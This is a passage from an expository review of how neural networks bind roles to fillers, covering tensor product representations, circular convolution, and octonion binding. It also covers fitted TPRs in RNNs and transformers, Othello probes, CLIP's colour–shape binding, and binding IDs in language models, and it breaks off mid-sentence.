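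How many bindings a vector can hold depends on what has to be recovered. Plate distinguishes recognising an item from reconstructing its vector. Choosing one of 1,024 known items takes 10 bits, so three pairs of these items take slightly less than 60 bits, however long the vectors are. Plate estimates that a convolution memory with 512 entries can comfortably store those three pairs. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) also defines capacity by the task. For four architectures, it bounds the number of dimensions needed to test whether an item belongs to a set, or to estimate how many items two sets share, with a given accuracy.

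In *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) asked whether any binding rule is much better than the existing ones. They considered every rule in which each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the products aᵢbⱼ of the two vectors' entries. Tensor products and circular convolution are both such rules, with different weights. They used random vectors and measured error as the average squared difference between the original and recovered entries, scaled so that recovering all zeros gives an error of 1.

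When a single pair is bound into a vector no longer than the originals, circular convolution has an error of 1/2. An optimisation program that started from random weights repeatedly reached 1/5. A change of coordinates revealed 8 × 8 blocks in the resulting weights, which had looked random. Hiratani and Sompolinsky recognised these blocks as the multiplication rule for octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. Their binding method cuts both vectors into chunks of eight entries and multiplies matching chunks as octonions. For chunks of K = 1, 2, 4 or 8 entries, the error is 2/(K + 2). Larger chunks don't help, because the equations that make this multiplication reversible have no solutions beyond eight dimensions.

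The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of pairs grows. With three pairs, the errors are 9/13 (about 0.69) for octonions and 3/4 for convolution. Hiratani and Sompolinsky also derived a limit for rules that recover the signal at full strength. Under a mild technical condition, if the original vectors have N entries, the result has M entries, and it holds L pairs, the error is at least

NL/M + a constant that does not depend on L.

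If the result is the same length as the originals, each extra pair adds at least as much noise as there is signal. The error is almost exactly L for convolution and L − 3/4 for octonion binding. Even random weights come close to this minimum when there are many pairs, provided that M is much smaller than N². A better formula therefore helps only when there are few pairs. With many pairs, reducing the noise requires a longer vector.

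The limit applies to reconstruction and is compatible with Plate's estimate for recognition. With three pairs in a convolution memory, the error is about 3, meaning the noise has three times the signal's power. The recovered vector still has a cosine of about 0.5 with the correct item, compared with around 0.04 for an unrelated one in 512 dimensions. Hiratani and Sompolinsky tested recognition with a dictionary of 5,000 items and vectors of only 96 entries. Octonion binding made fewer mistakes than convolution when there were few pairs, while convolution did about as well as random weights. All three did much better than chance with a dozen pairs, but this is a weak test because guessing would be wrong 99.98% of the time.

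### The two biting events again

For a fixed set of roles, all these schemes transform each filler by a rule that depends only on its role, and then add the results. Convolution with a role vector, for example, is the same as multiplication by a matrix built from that vector. The final vector is still a weighted sum of directions, except that binary vectors need a majority vote after the addition. Each direction now stands for a filler in a role, such as "dog as agent".

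These directions share parts, unlike the unanalysed role tags that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. With 1,000 fillers and 20 roles, there are 20,000 directions, one for each filler-role pair, all built from 1,020 vectors. A network with vectors for "dog" and "patient" could represent a dog as a patient even if it had never done so before. Smolensky argued that such a network need not merely implement a symbol system, because it could process a tensor product representation by weighing many soft constraints in parallel instead of applying symbolic rules one at a time.

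A plain TPR still confuses two events of the same kind, as simple role tags do. For "The dog bit the man and the cat bit the mouse", it is

dog ⊗ agent + man ⊗ patient + cat ⊗ agent + mouse ⊗ patient
= (dog + cat) ⊗ agent + (man + mouse) ⊗ patient.

Unbinding the agent role gives "dog + cat", and unbinding the patient role gives "man + mouse". Smolensky made the same point with letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", storing the strings *ab* and *cd* together gives the same vector as storing *ad* and *cb*.

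A related problem affects readouts even when the vector stores only one event. The encodings of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum as those of "dog bites dog" and "man bites man". Therefore, no weighted sum of the vector's entries can be above a threshold for the first two sentences and below it for the last two. A network would need a nonlinear step to detect whether the biter and the victim are of the same kind.

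One remedy for the confusion between events is to represent each event number by a vector and bind it to that event's pairs:

dog ⊗ agent ⊗ e₁ + man ⊗ patient ⊗ e₁ + cat ⊗ agent ⊗ e₂ + mouse ⊗ patient ⊗ e₂.

Finding the dog's victim then takes two steps. Unbinding "dog" and "agent" gives e₁, and unbinding "patient" and e₁ gives "man".

Another remedy is to bind the participants to each other. Smolensky showed that *ab* and *cd* no longer get confused with *ad* and *cb* if the role of *a* is "comes before *b*". Similarly, "dog" can fill the role "biter of the man", built by binding "biter" to "man". In the example of coloured shapes, red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle differs from blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle because each colour is bound to its shape. Whole events can also be fillers, as in Plate's sentence about hunger. Binding one bite to "cause" and the other to "effect" distinguishes "The dog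 bit the man because the cat bit the mouse" from the sentence with the two bites swapped.

These remedies all require at least one more level of binding. With tensor products, binding a third vector of 1,000 entries increases the size from a million numbers to a billion. Convolution keeps the length at 1,000, but the two bites together add four bound items to the same vector, and each item makes the others harder to read.

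## Do trained networks store role and content as separable factors?

Smolensky and Plate designed their codes by hand, whereas a trained network learns its own. Role and content are separable factors in such a network only if its directions for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" are built from shared parts, as they are in a TPR. To test this, researchers have fitted TPRs to networks not designed to use them.

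### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce sequences of up to six digits. One half of each network, the encoder, compresses the sequence into a single vector, and the other half, the decoder, writes the digits back out. The researchers then fitted a TPR to the encoder's vectors. They decided what should count as a role, such as "third from the left". An optimisation program then found a vector for each digit, a vector for each role, and a linear map W that turns the summed outer products into a vector of the right length:

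encoding ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ).

To test the fit, they removed the encoder and gave the decoder the formula's output, with no further training. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of roles. For a network that read from left to right, the decoder got over 99% of the sequences right when each role combined a digit's distances from both ends. Positions counted only from the left gave 87%, and those counted only from the right gave 11%. A network that combined digits along a tree matched only roles that specified a place in the tree. None of the six role schemes fitted a network that read in both directions, though that network reproduced only 83% of the sequences even with its own encoder.

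Results were much weaker for real sentences. For four sentence encoders of the time, a formula that gave every word the same role, making it a bag of words, did about as well as formulas with structured roles on judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity. Structured roles helped somewhat on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a tree-based encoder, a classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vectors as for the encoder's own in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58% with a single role. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these encoders stored a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure.

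### When is a good fit informative?

When the role vectors have at least as many entries as there are roles, and the filler vectors at least as many as there are fillers, a close fit shows only that the encoding is a sum of one vector per filler–role pair. The optimisation program can then set "dog" and "agent" to (1, 0), and "man" and "patient" to (0, 1). Each of the four outer products is a grid with a single 1, in a different cell. W has a separate column for each cell, and the columns can be set independently, so W can turn the four grids into four unrelated vectors. The formula therefore fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's unanalysed role tags just as well as it fits a code with shared parts.

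McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, confirmed this with networks whose structure they knew. One encoder computed a TPR. Another added together independent random vectors, one for each letter in each position. The researchers froze both encoders and trained decoders to copy letter sequences from their output. A fitted TPR could replace either encoder with little loss. The results differed only when the researchers left certain pairs, such as C in third place, out of the fitting and then tested on sequences that contained them. The TPR fitted to the first encoder still worked, while the one fitted to the second failed completely.

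Unseen pairs are a good test of the formula because their vectors were not used to fit it. If the network builds its pairs from shared parts, we can estimate the filler vector for "man" from sentences with "man" as agent, and the patient role's effect on filler vectors from sentences with other patients. Together, these determine the vector for "man" as patient. Data on other pairs can't determine it if each pair has an unrelated vector.

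Compression is another source of evidence. A formula with short role and filler vectors can't fit every pair independently, because it reuses the same vectors across pairs. The fewer parameters it has compared with a list of all the pair vectors, the less its flexibility can explain a good fit.

### An Othello board in two factors

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for this kind of compression in an eight-layer transformer trained on the moves of 20 million Othello games. Its activation vectors have 512 entries. The usual linear probe labels each square "empty", "current player's piece" or "opponent's piece", which the paper calls colours. This probe is 99% accurate, and it has a separate direction for each colour on each of the 64 squares, for a total of 192 directions, or 98,304 numbers.

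The factored probe treats squares as roles and colours as fillers. It has a vector r of 52 entries for each square, a vector f of two entries for each colour, and a linear map M that turns the activation vector x into a 52 × 2 matrix B, the binding matrix. The score for colour c on square s is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c, where B = M(x),

and the probe picks the colour with the highest score. Two entries are enough for three colours because only the differences between the scores matter. The parameters number 64 × 52 for the squares, 3 × 2 for the colours and 52 × 2 × 512 for M. The total is 56,582, about 58% of the linear probe's, and accuracy is again 99%. Another version splits each square into a row and a column, with separate vectors for each, and does about as well with 65,670 parameters.

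Because B depends linearly on x, each score is still the inner product of x with a fixed direction. Passing the outer product rₛ ⊗ f_c backwards through M gives that direction:

w(s, c) = Mᵀ(rₛ ⊗ f_c).

The factored probe thus implies 192 linear directions, which the researchers compared with those of the independently trained linear probes. The match was almost perfect with 64 entries per square vector, but at that size each square can have its own row of B, so the factored probe is just a rearrangement of the linear one. With 56 entries, there are too few rows for each square to have its own, and the cosines between the two sets of directions were still high.

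Lee and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. They picked an occupied square, changed its colour or emptied it, and computed the corresponding change in B, which is rₛ ⊗ (f_new − f_old). They converted this into a change in the activation vector, applied it at every layer, and compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions there were almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once, so the network clearly uses the information. But adding the linear probe's directions worked about as well, so the edits give no reason to prefer the factored description.

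To test whether a compressed version of the linear probe could do as well as the factored probe, the researchers kept only the strongest k components of the linear probe's 192 × 512 matrix. Accuracy fell to 85% at k = 80, which takes about as many parameters as the factored probe, and reached 99% at k = 120, which takes 50% more parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, because its matrix B passes on 104 numbers, compared with 80 for the linear probe at k = 80, and because the researchers trained the factored probe for accuracy but only truncated the linear one.

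One of their controls raises a bigger doubt. They made artificial activation vectors by giving each of the 192 square–colour pairs a random vector and adding up the 64 that describe a given board. In this code, pairs with the same square or colour have no component in common, yet a factored probe trained on it was also 99% accurate. This is probably because 192 random directions in 512 dimensions are linearly independent, so some map M sends each of them to exactly the outer product that the probe needs. M can therefore create factors that the code lacks, just as W can hide the lack of factors in a fitted TPR. High accuracy with few parameters is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores the board.

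The square vectors are better evidence, because their geometry does differ between the network and the random code. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board, far more than in the controls. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the cosine between their vectors, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for a control with randomly coloured boards. So the network's directions for neighbouring squares have something in common that the statistics of the game do not fully explain. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board as a TPR, or that it has separate subspaces for squares and colours.

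### Six transformers and one kind of sentence

Zhang and McCoy predicted activation vectors from the input instead of reading the input from the vectors. Their tensor product encoder is the 2018 formula plus a constant vector. They first fitted it to three types of recurrent network that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. It explained an average of 94% of the variation in the networks' vectors. When it replaced the original encoder, the decoder got 99.97% of the sequences right.

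They then tested six transformers on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 possible nouns and five verbs. Three were embedding models, which compress a text into one vector. The other three were language models, for which they used the final layer's vector at the full stop. The table shows the share of variation that the formula explained in each model, along with results for SAEs.

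| Model | Explained by the formula | Trained SAE: variation rebuilt | Trained SAE: feature quality | SAE built from the formula: variation rebuilt | SAE built from the formula: feature quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding models* | | | | | |
| ModernBERT | 94% | 98% | 72.5% | 93% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92% | 99% | 92.6% | 97% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90% | 98% | 80.8% | 92% | 99.5% |
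| *Language models* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 97% | 94.1% | 99% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 94.0% | 98% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 99% | 97.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the formula fits the language models less well because nothing in their training requires the full stop to summarise the sentence. Only three words vary, and the formula can assign any vector to each word in each role. Unless the optimisation fell short, the unexplained 26 to 36% must therefore come from effects of particular combinations of words, which no sum over individual words can capture.

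From the fitted formula they then derived four standard tools of interpretability research.

**Analogies.** If h(2 1 7) is the vector for the sequence 2, 1, 7, the formula predicts that h(2 1 7) − h(3 1 0) + h(3 5 0) will be close to h(2 5 7), because changing the second token from 1 to 5 adds W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂) whatever the other tokens are. In the recurrent networks, the vector nearest to the result was the correct one in 99.2% of cases. Differences computed from the formula worked at least as well as differences between real vectors.

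The probe for the subject approximately inverts W, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with each word's filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into an ordinary linear probe that needs no training of its own. For EmbeddingGemma, probes constructed this way matched trained ones at nearly 100%. For ModernBERT, they identified the subject in 90% of sentences, compared with 99% for a trained probe. The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained probes failed. For the first token of a sequence in a GRU (a type of recurrent network) that reversed its input, the constructed probe scored 57% and the trained one 59%.

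**Sparse autoencoders.** The same calculation gives an SAE with one feature for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject". Feature quality in the table is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence that contains its word in that role than on one that doesn't. The built SAEs score higher than SAEs trained without labels, but they are given the right list of features, and SAEs trained with that list scored at least 97%. In the language models, the built SAEs also reconstruct far more of the variation than the formula explains, because an SAE receives the activation vector itself and can adjust every coefficient, while the formula receives only the words.

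**Activation patching.** They gave language models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and patched in activations from a prompt about a linguist. Then they repeated the experiment with patches computed from the formula by replacing "actor" with "linguist" in the subject role. Across layers and positions, the effects of the real and computed patches correlated at above 0.999 in all three models.

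None of the four requires separable factors. Any code that adds up one vector per word and role supports both the analogies and the patches, since the unchanged words cancel whether or not the vectors share parts. The probes and SAEs do reuse a word's filler vector across roles, but this is no constraint when the vectors have enough dimensions, and Zhang and McCoy deliberately used enough. The role vectors had four entries for three roles, and the filler vectors had 128 or 256 entries for 82 words. W alone therefore has 512 or 1,024 columns, whereas a plain list would need 159 vectors, one for each possible subject, object and verb. Factoring adds parameters here, although it saved them in the Othello study. The fits do show that a single vector distinguishes "linguist as subject" from "linguist as object", largely by adding a different direction for each.

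### Pairs left out of the fit

The more telling experiment is in an appendix to the same paper. For each of the six positions, Zhang and McCoy chose one token and excluded every sequence with that token in that position from the fitting. They then tested on sequences containing at least one of the excluded token-position pairs. The decoder got 94% of these right on average. Accuracy was 100% for simple recurrent networks, about 95% for LSTMs (another recurrent design), and, for the GRUs, 91% at reversing and 82% at copying.

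These scores alone do not prove that the parts are shared. If a sequence has only one unseen pair, the decoder can place the token by elimination, provided it can tell which token is left over and which position is empty. The equivalent test on sentences avoids this problem because it compares whole vectors. During fitting, seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The formula explained 95% of the variation in sentences that contained these unseen pairs, compared with 97% in other new sentences. But this test covered only the three embedding models.

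For language models, the evidence comes from the 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues. They trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct a list or sentence from a language model's vector at the full stop, then gave it the formula's vectors instead. To rule out success by elimination, they used a stricter standard, the chance of guessing which leftover word goes in which empty place. With n unseen pairs there are n! possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 1 time in 120 when n is 5. In all seven language models tested, the formula did far better than chance on larger numbers of unseen pairs, except in some cases at the first layer.

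It did so only with a penalty that pushed unneeded entries of the role and filler vectors to zero. In trials on three of the models, run to set the penalty's strength, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. A fit without such a penalty can therefore miss shared structure.

They also replaced all of GPT-OSS-20B's vectors for the variable part of a prompt, at every layer, with the output of fitted formulas. Performance on arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The formulas also worked for unseen pairs in every task except arithmetic, where accuracy with two unseen pairs was no better than guessing (43%), even with the penalty. The good fit for arithmetic may therefore depend on separate vectors for each number in each position.

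Across 31 kinds of edit to these vectors, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time. For example, the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model behaved as if the economists were polite. Editing the vector at a word's own position was usually enough to change the word. Changing a word's role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at other positions, so information about structure seems to be spread over several tokens.

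In all these studies, the researchers chose the roles, and most of the sentences followed fixed templates. In templates like "the linguist will see the student", the subject is always the second word, so a fit cannot show whether the role is "subject" or "second word". When McCoy and colleagues used sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted the vectors at the full stop considerably better than roles based on syntax. The formula's vectors were easier to decode than the real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the small transformer recovered 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models have this structure only approximately, and that the formula removes the noise. A fit also cannot identify the binding rule, because circular convolution and the other compact schemes are all TPRs followed by a particular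 linear map.

Although the formula had not been fitted to the unseen pairs, the network had been trained on the same words in many different positions, so these results don't show that networks are strongly systematic in Hadley's sense. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce shared structure only for combinations that appear in the training data.

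### Position stored as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that linear methods miss. They trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30. They first looked for a separate subspace, or set of directions, for each position. If a position has its own subspace, copying that subspace's contents from another sequence's vector should change only the token at that position. They then looked for a subspace for each pair of adjacent tokens. Finally, they tested whether position determines the size of a token's vector rather than its direction. The table shows how often edits based on each hypothesis produced the intended sequence.

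| Units in the network | Subspace per position | Subspace per adjacent pair | Size per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the last hypothesis explains the smallest networks. Suppose token *a* is (1, 0), token *b* is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token by 1 and the second by 0.1. Then

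- *aa* becomes (1.1, 0)
- *ab* becomes (1, 0.1)
- *ba* becomes (0.1, 1)
- *bb* becomes (0, 1.1).

The larger entry always gives the first token. The second token is *a* when the first entry is 1.1 or 0.1, and *b* when it is 1 or 0. The four points lie on a straight line with the answers alternating along it, so no linear probe can separate them. The network reads the second token by producing the first, receiving it back as input, removing its contribution and reading what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In networks with 64 units, linear probes could not decode the sequence, and neither could small nonlinear probes that had to produce it all at once. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time was 98% accurate.

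They present this as a counterexample to the claim that networks encode everything linearly. Zhang and McCoy reply that it is a problem for the idea that each concept has one direction, but not for TPRs. Linear probes also did poorly at some positions in their own GRUs and LSTMs, yet the fitted formula could replace the encoders almost perfectly.

In the onion code, the state is a sum of token vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends only on position. This is a tensor product representation (TPR) whose role vectors have a single entry. Single-entry role vectors for different positions cannot be linearly independent, so exact linear unbinding is impossible. But role and content are still separate factors, because the token determines each vector's direction and the position determines its size. The onion code is therefore evidence for separable factors, but against the claim that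 they can always be read out linearly.

The experimental part of the reply is less complete, because Zhang and McCoy tested networks with 256 units but not those with 48 or 64, where the onion code was the only explanation that worked. At 256 units, Csordás and colleagues had most success with subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens. A sum over single tokens could not reproduce a code that gave each pair its own unrelated vector. But edits to single tokens worked 91% of the time at that size, so the code there must be close to a sum over single tokens.

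It is unclear how far the onion code extends beyond small recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers, and they note that the code suits a memory that the network reads in order, not one where it must look up any item at any time.

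## Does giving each word its own vector solve the problem?

A transformer keeps a separate vector at each token, so in "a green square and a blue circle" it could store "green" in the vector at "square" and "blue" in the vector at "circle". Neither vector would then contain both colours, so sharing a vector would be enough to bind a colour to its shape (binding by co-location).

### How an adjective reaches its noun

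Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple version, in which a layer adds information about the previous token:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Here tᵢ is the vector at position i before the layer, t′ᵢ is the vector after it, and A is a fixed matrix. The vector at "square" becomes square + A green, and the vector at "circle" becomes circle + A blue. This is additive matrix binding, with a separate slot for the previous word.

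Most attention heads can draw on any earlier token. To update the vector at "circle", a head multiplies that vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position up to "circle" by another matrix to get a key. Each position's score is the inner product of its key with the query. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the weights add to 1. Suppose "blue" has a score of 5, "green" has 2, and the other five tokens have 0. The weights are then 0.92 for "blue", 0.05 for "green" and less than 0.01 for each of the others, so the vector at "circle" receives information mostly from "blue".

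Both words name colours, so if the scores depended only on meaning, each colour would have a weight of 0.49 and the circle's vector would contain green and blue equally. The word vectors must also contain information about position or grammar that gives the right adjective a higher score. Attention therefore has to select the correct pair before co-location can represent it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the process with "A scared, winged creature". A head adds "scared" and "winged" to the vector at "creature", which makes "fly" a more likely next word than "stroll". The example is imagined, but there is evidence that models do collect information at particular tokens. According to research reviewed in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), when language models recall facts learned in training, they gather information about a subject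 at the subject's own token, and attention later retrieves it from there. For facts stated in the prompt, *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that models collect information about a group of related entities at the last entity in the group.

However, attributes do not always move to nouns. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) found that information tends to flow from informative words to uninformative ones. The vectors of informative words stay fairly stable across sentences, so a specific noun may absorb less from its adjectives than it would in the simple account.

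### Fitting a scene into one vector

CLIP, an image–text model from OpenAI, uses one encoder to compress an image into a single vector and another to do the same for a caption, so its output has no separate vectors for individual words. Training on 400 million pairs gave matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP can therefore label an image by choosing the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's.

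Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP binds colours to shapes in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* They generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and gave CLIP five captions to choose from, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the correct caption might be "red cube", with "red sphere" and "yellow cube" among the wrong ones. Another test used spatial relations, such as "cube behind sphere". They also trained CLIP further on some combinations and tested it on others.

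| Test | Original CLIP, held-out combinations | Further training, familiar combinations | Further training, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 92% | 99% | 79% |
| Two objects | 31% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Spatial relation | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A model that recognised every colour and shape but not which colour went with which shape could rule out two of the five captions in the two-object test, because they mention something absent from the image. Guessing among the other three would give 33%, close to CLIP's 31%. But CLIP scored only 7% on another set of combinations, so it also seems biased towards some captions regardless of the image. That bias could also explain the 0% on spatial relations, since every image in that test set showed a cylinder in front of a cube. With further training, CLIP learned the combinations it was trained on but did not generalise to others.

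Lewis and colleagues also replaced the text encoder with a role–filler code based on Plate's circular convolution. It scored 20% on held-out combinations with two objects, no better than guessing. But the image vectors stayed fixed, so a better caption code could help only if those vectors stored the pairings in a compatible form.

CLIP's failure to match images with captions could mean that its vectors lack the pairings of colour and shape, or that its two encoders store them differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* by training linear probes on each encoder separately. For each shape, a probe predicted its colour in scenes with two objects, and the test scenes contained colour–shape pairs that the probe had not seen. On CLEVR, a standard set of images of simple solids, the probes were 96% accurate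 for image vectors and 100% for caption vectors. Yet when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time. Multiplying the caption vectors by a single matrix, trained on correct and swapped captions, raised this to 95%. Both encoders had therefore stored the pairings, but in different ways.

The probe results are less impressive than they look. Koishigarina and colleagues give the chance level as 12%, but a probe that read only which two colours were present would be right half the time. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* found that probes identified objects with 60 to 71% accuracy from the vectors of untrained encoders. Probes on trained CLIP do much better than that with two objects, but their accuracy on its image vectors fell to around 60% in crowded scenes.

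The same study found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. This sum explains up to 92% of the variation in caption vectors and 84% in image vectors. Each object vector is a conjunctive feature, such as "green square". The researchers also trained small networks to predict scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes. For unfamiliar objects, the predicted image vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but they contained the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP therefore seems to combine each pair of colour and shape in its own way, which would make its object vectors much like the unanalysed features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

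Similar models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes did learn a general rule. The best-fitting formula for them included an entry-by-entry product of colour and shape vectors, which is another way to compress a tensor product. With 125,000 possible objects, raising the share seen in training from 30% to 40% raised accuracy on unfamiliar ones from below chance to nearly perfect. These models compare vectors by cosine, as CLIP does, so their success counts against the argument in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that the geometry of such a space prevents it from keeping different bindings apart.

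*Formalizing the Binding Problem* compared one vector with many in the same network. DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, divides an image into a grid of patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. Probes recovered 48.5% of the information about which objects were present from the summary vector and 92.2% from the patch vectors. Part of the gap may be because the patch vectors together contain far more numbers. Some of the information about which objects were present follows from a list of the colours and shapes in the image. A linear probe recovered less than 1% of the rest from the summary vector, while a nonlinear probe recovered 42%. Linear probes had worked well on CLIP's vectors for two objects, but they may miss most of the binding in a crowded scene.

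### Which patches belong to the same object?

An object in a photograph usually covers several patches, so separate vectors create a new task: the network has to represent which of them belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this information with a probe that takes the vectors x and y of two patches and computes

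σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b).

The matrices W₁ and W₂ project the vectors onto a few learned directions, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability that the patches belong to the same object. An attention score is also an inner product of two projected vectors, so a head could in principle use the same information.

The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, 82.9% on CLIP's image encoder and only 76.3% on MAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in missing patches. Answering "different" for every pair would be right 72.6% of the time. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee binding. In an image with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped objects by type.

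Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. At layer 18, they took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. A retrained output stage then outlined individual objects less well, with its score falling from 35% to 28%. They caution that this does not establish a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

An accuracy of 90% also hides large differences between objects. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the probe correctly grouped two patches of the same object 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more, mainly because of the distance between patches. For large objects in DINOv3, a newer model, the probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell from 0.74 for the closest patches to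 0.50 for the farthest. Some decline is expected because nearby patches tend to look alike. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance or size did not remove the gap. The signal therefore mixes nearness, class and identity. *I Walk the Line* (2026) found that contour continuity also contributes to the signal, and identified attention heads that help produce it.

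### Facts that come too late

In "the square is green", the attribute comes after its noun. Information in a GPT-style model flows only forwards, so the vector at "square" is the same at every layer as in "the square is blue". The model can still combine the noun and attribute at "green" by copying information about "square" forward. Co-location therefore often happens at whichever of the two words comes later.

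This makes some questions harder than others. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain "Tim", but not the reverse. To answer "What does Tim love?", a model can look up the position that contains a copy of "Tim" and output the word there. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is at a position whose vector contains nothing about "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the model must first retrieve a pointer to "Tim".

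A model also cannot revise what it has already stored. In "The red box was empty. Tom painted it blue", the vector at "box" may still contain "red", and the model can only store "blue" at later tokens. To give the box's current colour, the model has to find both facts and determine which one still holds.

Repeating the text partly overcomes this restriction. In "The square is green. The square is green", the second "square" can receive information from the first "green". *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that performance on tasks that require a label for every token improved with each repetition. Earlier studies had found no gain from extra repetitions on tasks that require one label for a whole text. The difference makes sense if the restriction most affects tokens that come before the relevant information. Vision transformers and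 text models such as ModernBERT do not have this problem, because their attention works in both directions.

### Several facts at one token

Co-location also fails when one token has to hold several facts that must be kept separate. For example, if a head adds all four adjectives in "a dark green and light blue flag" to the vector at "flag" with equal weight, the result is the same as for "a light green and dark blue flag".

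Moving the information in two steps doesn't help if both steps only add transformed vectors. Suppose one layer turns the vector at "green" into green + A dark and the vector at "blue" into blue + A light. If a head in the next layer copies both to "flag" with equal weight and a matrix B, the vector there gains an equal share of

B green + BA dark + B blue + BA light.

Swapping "dark" and "light" gives the same sum. To distinguish the shades, the network could use an MLP to form a conjunctive feature, "dark green", before the second step. It could also copy the two colours with different weights or different heads, which would act as role tags. Both methods bind information within a single vector, which the network still needs to do even though each word has its own vector.

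The same need arises wherever a token summarises a longer passage, such as the last token of a prompt or the full stop in Zhang and McCoy's sentences. CLIP's encoders are transformers with many vectors inside, but the problem still arises when they compress their input into one vector.

With a separate vector for each word, a transformer doesn't have to keep all the objects in a scene distinct within one sum, but it does have to determine which vectors belong together. Given "The square is green. The circle is blue. What colour is the square?", the model stores the two colours at different tokens and still has to find the one that goes with "square". To allow this, the vector at "green" must contain either a copy of "square" or a marker that it shares with the vector at "square".

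## How do language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models keep several entity-attribute pairs apart by, roughly, numbering the pairs and storing each pair's number at both of its tokens. They call the number a binding ID. It serves the same purpose as the event number in "dog as agent of event 1", except that it connects items in different vectors.

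### Content plus a marker

In Feng and Steinhardt's main example, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and must then name the city Bob lives in. These facts appear only in the prompt, so the model cannot have learned them in training and must represent the pairs in its activations. They propose that the model numbers the pairs 0 and 1, and that each activation is the sum of a content vector and an ID vector.

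| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| Alice | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) |
| France | f_A(France) + b_A(0) |
| Bob | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) |
| Thailand | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) |

In general, an entity e and an attribute a in pair k have the activations

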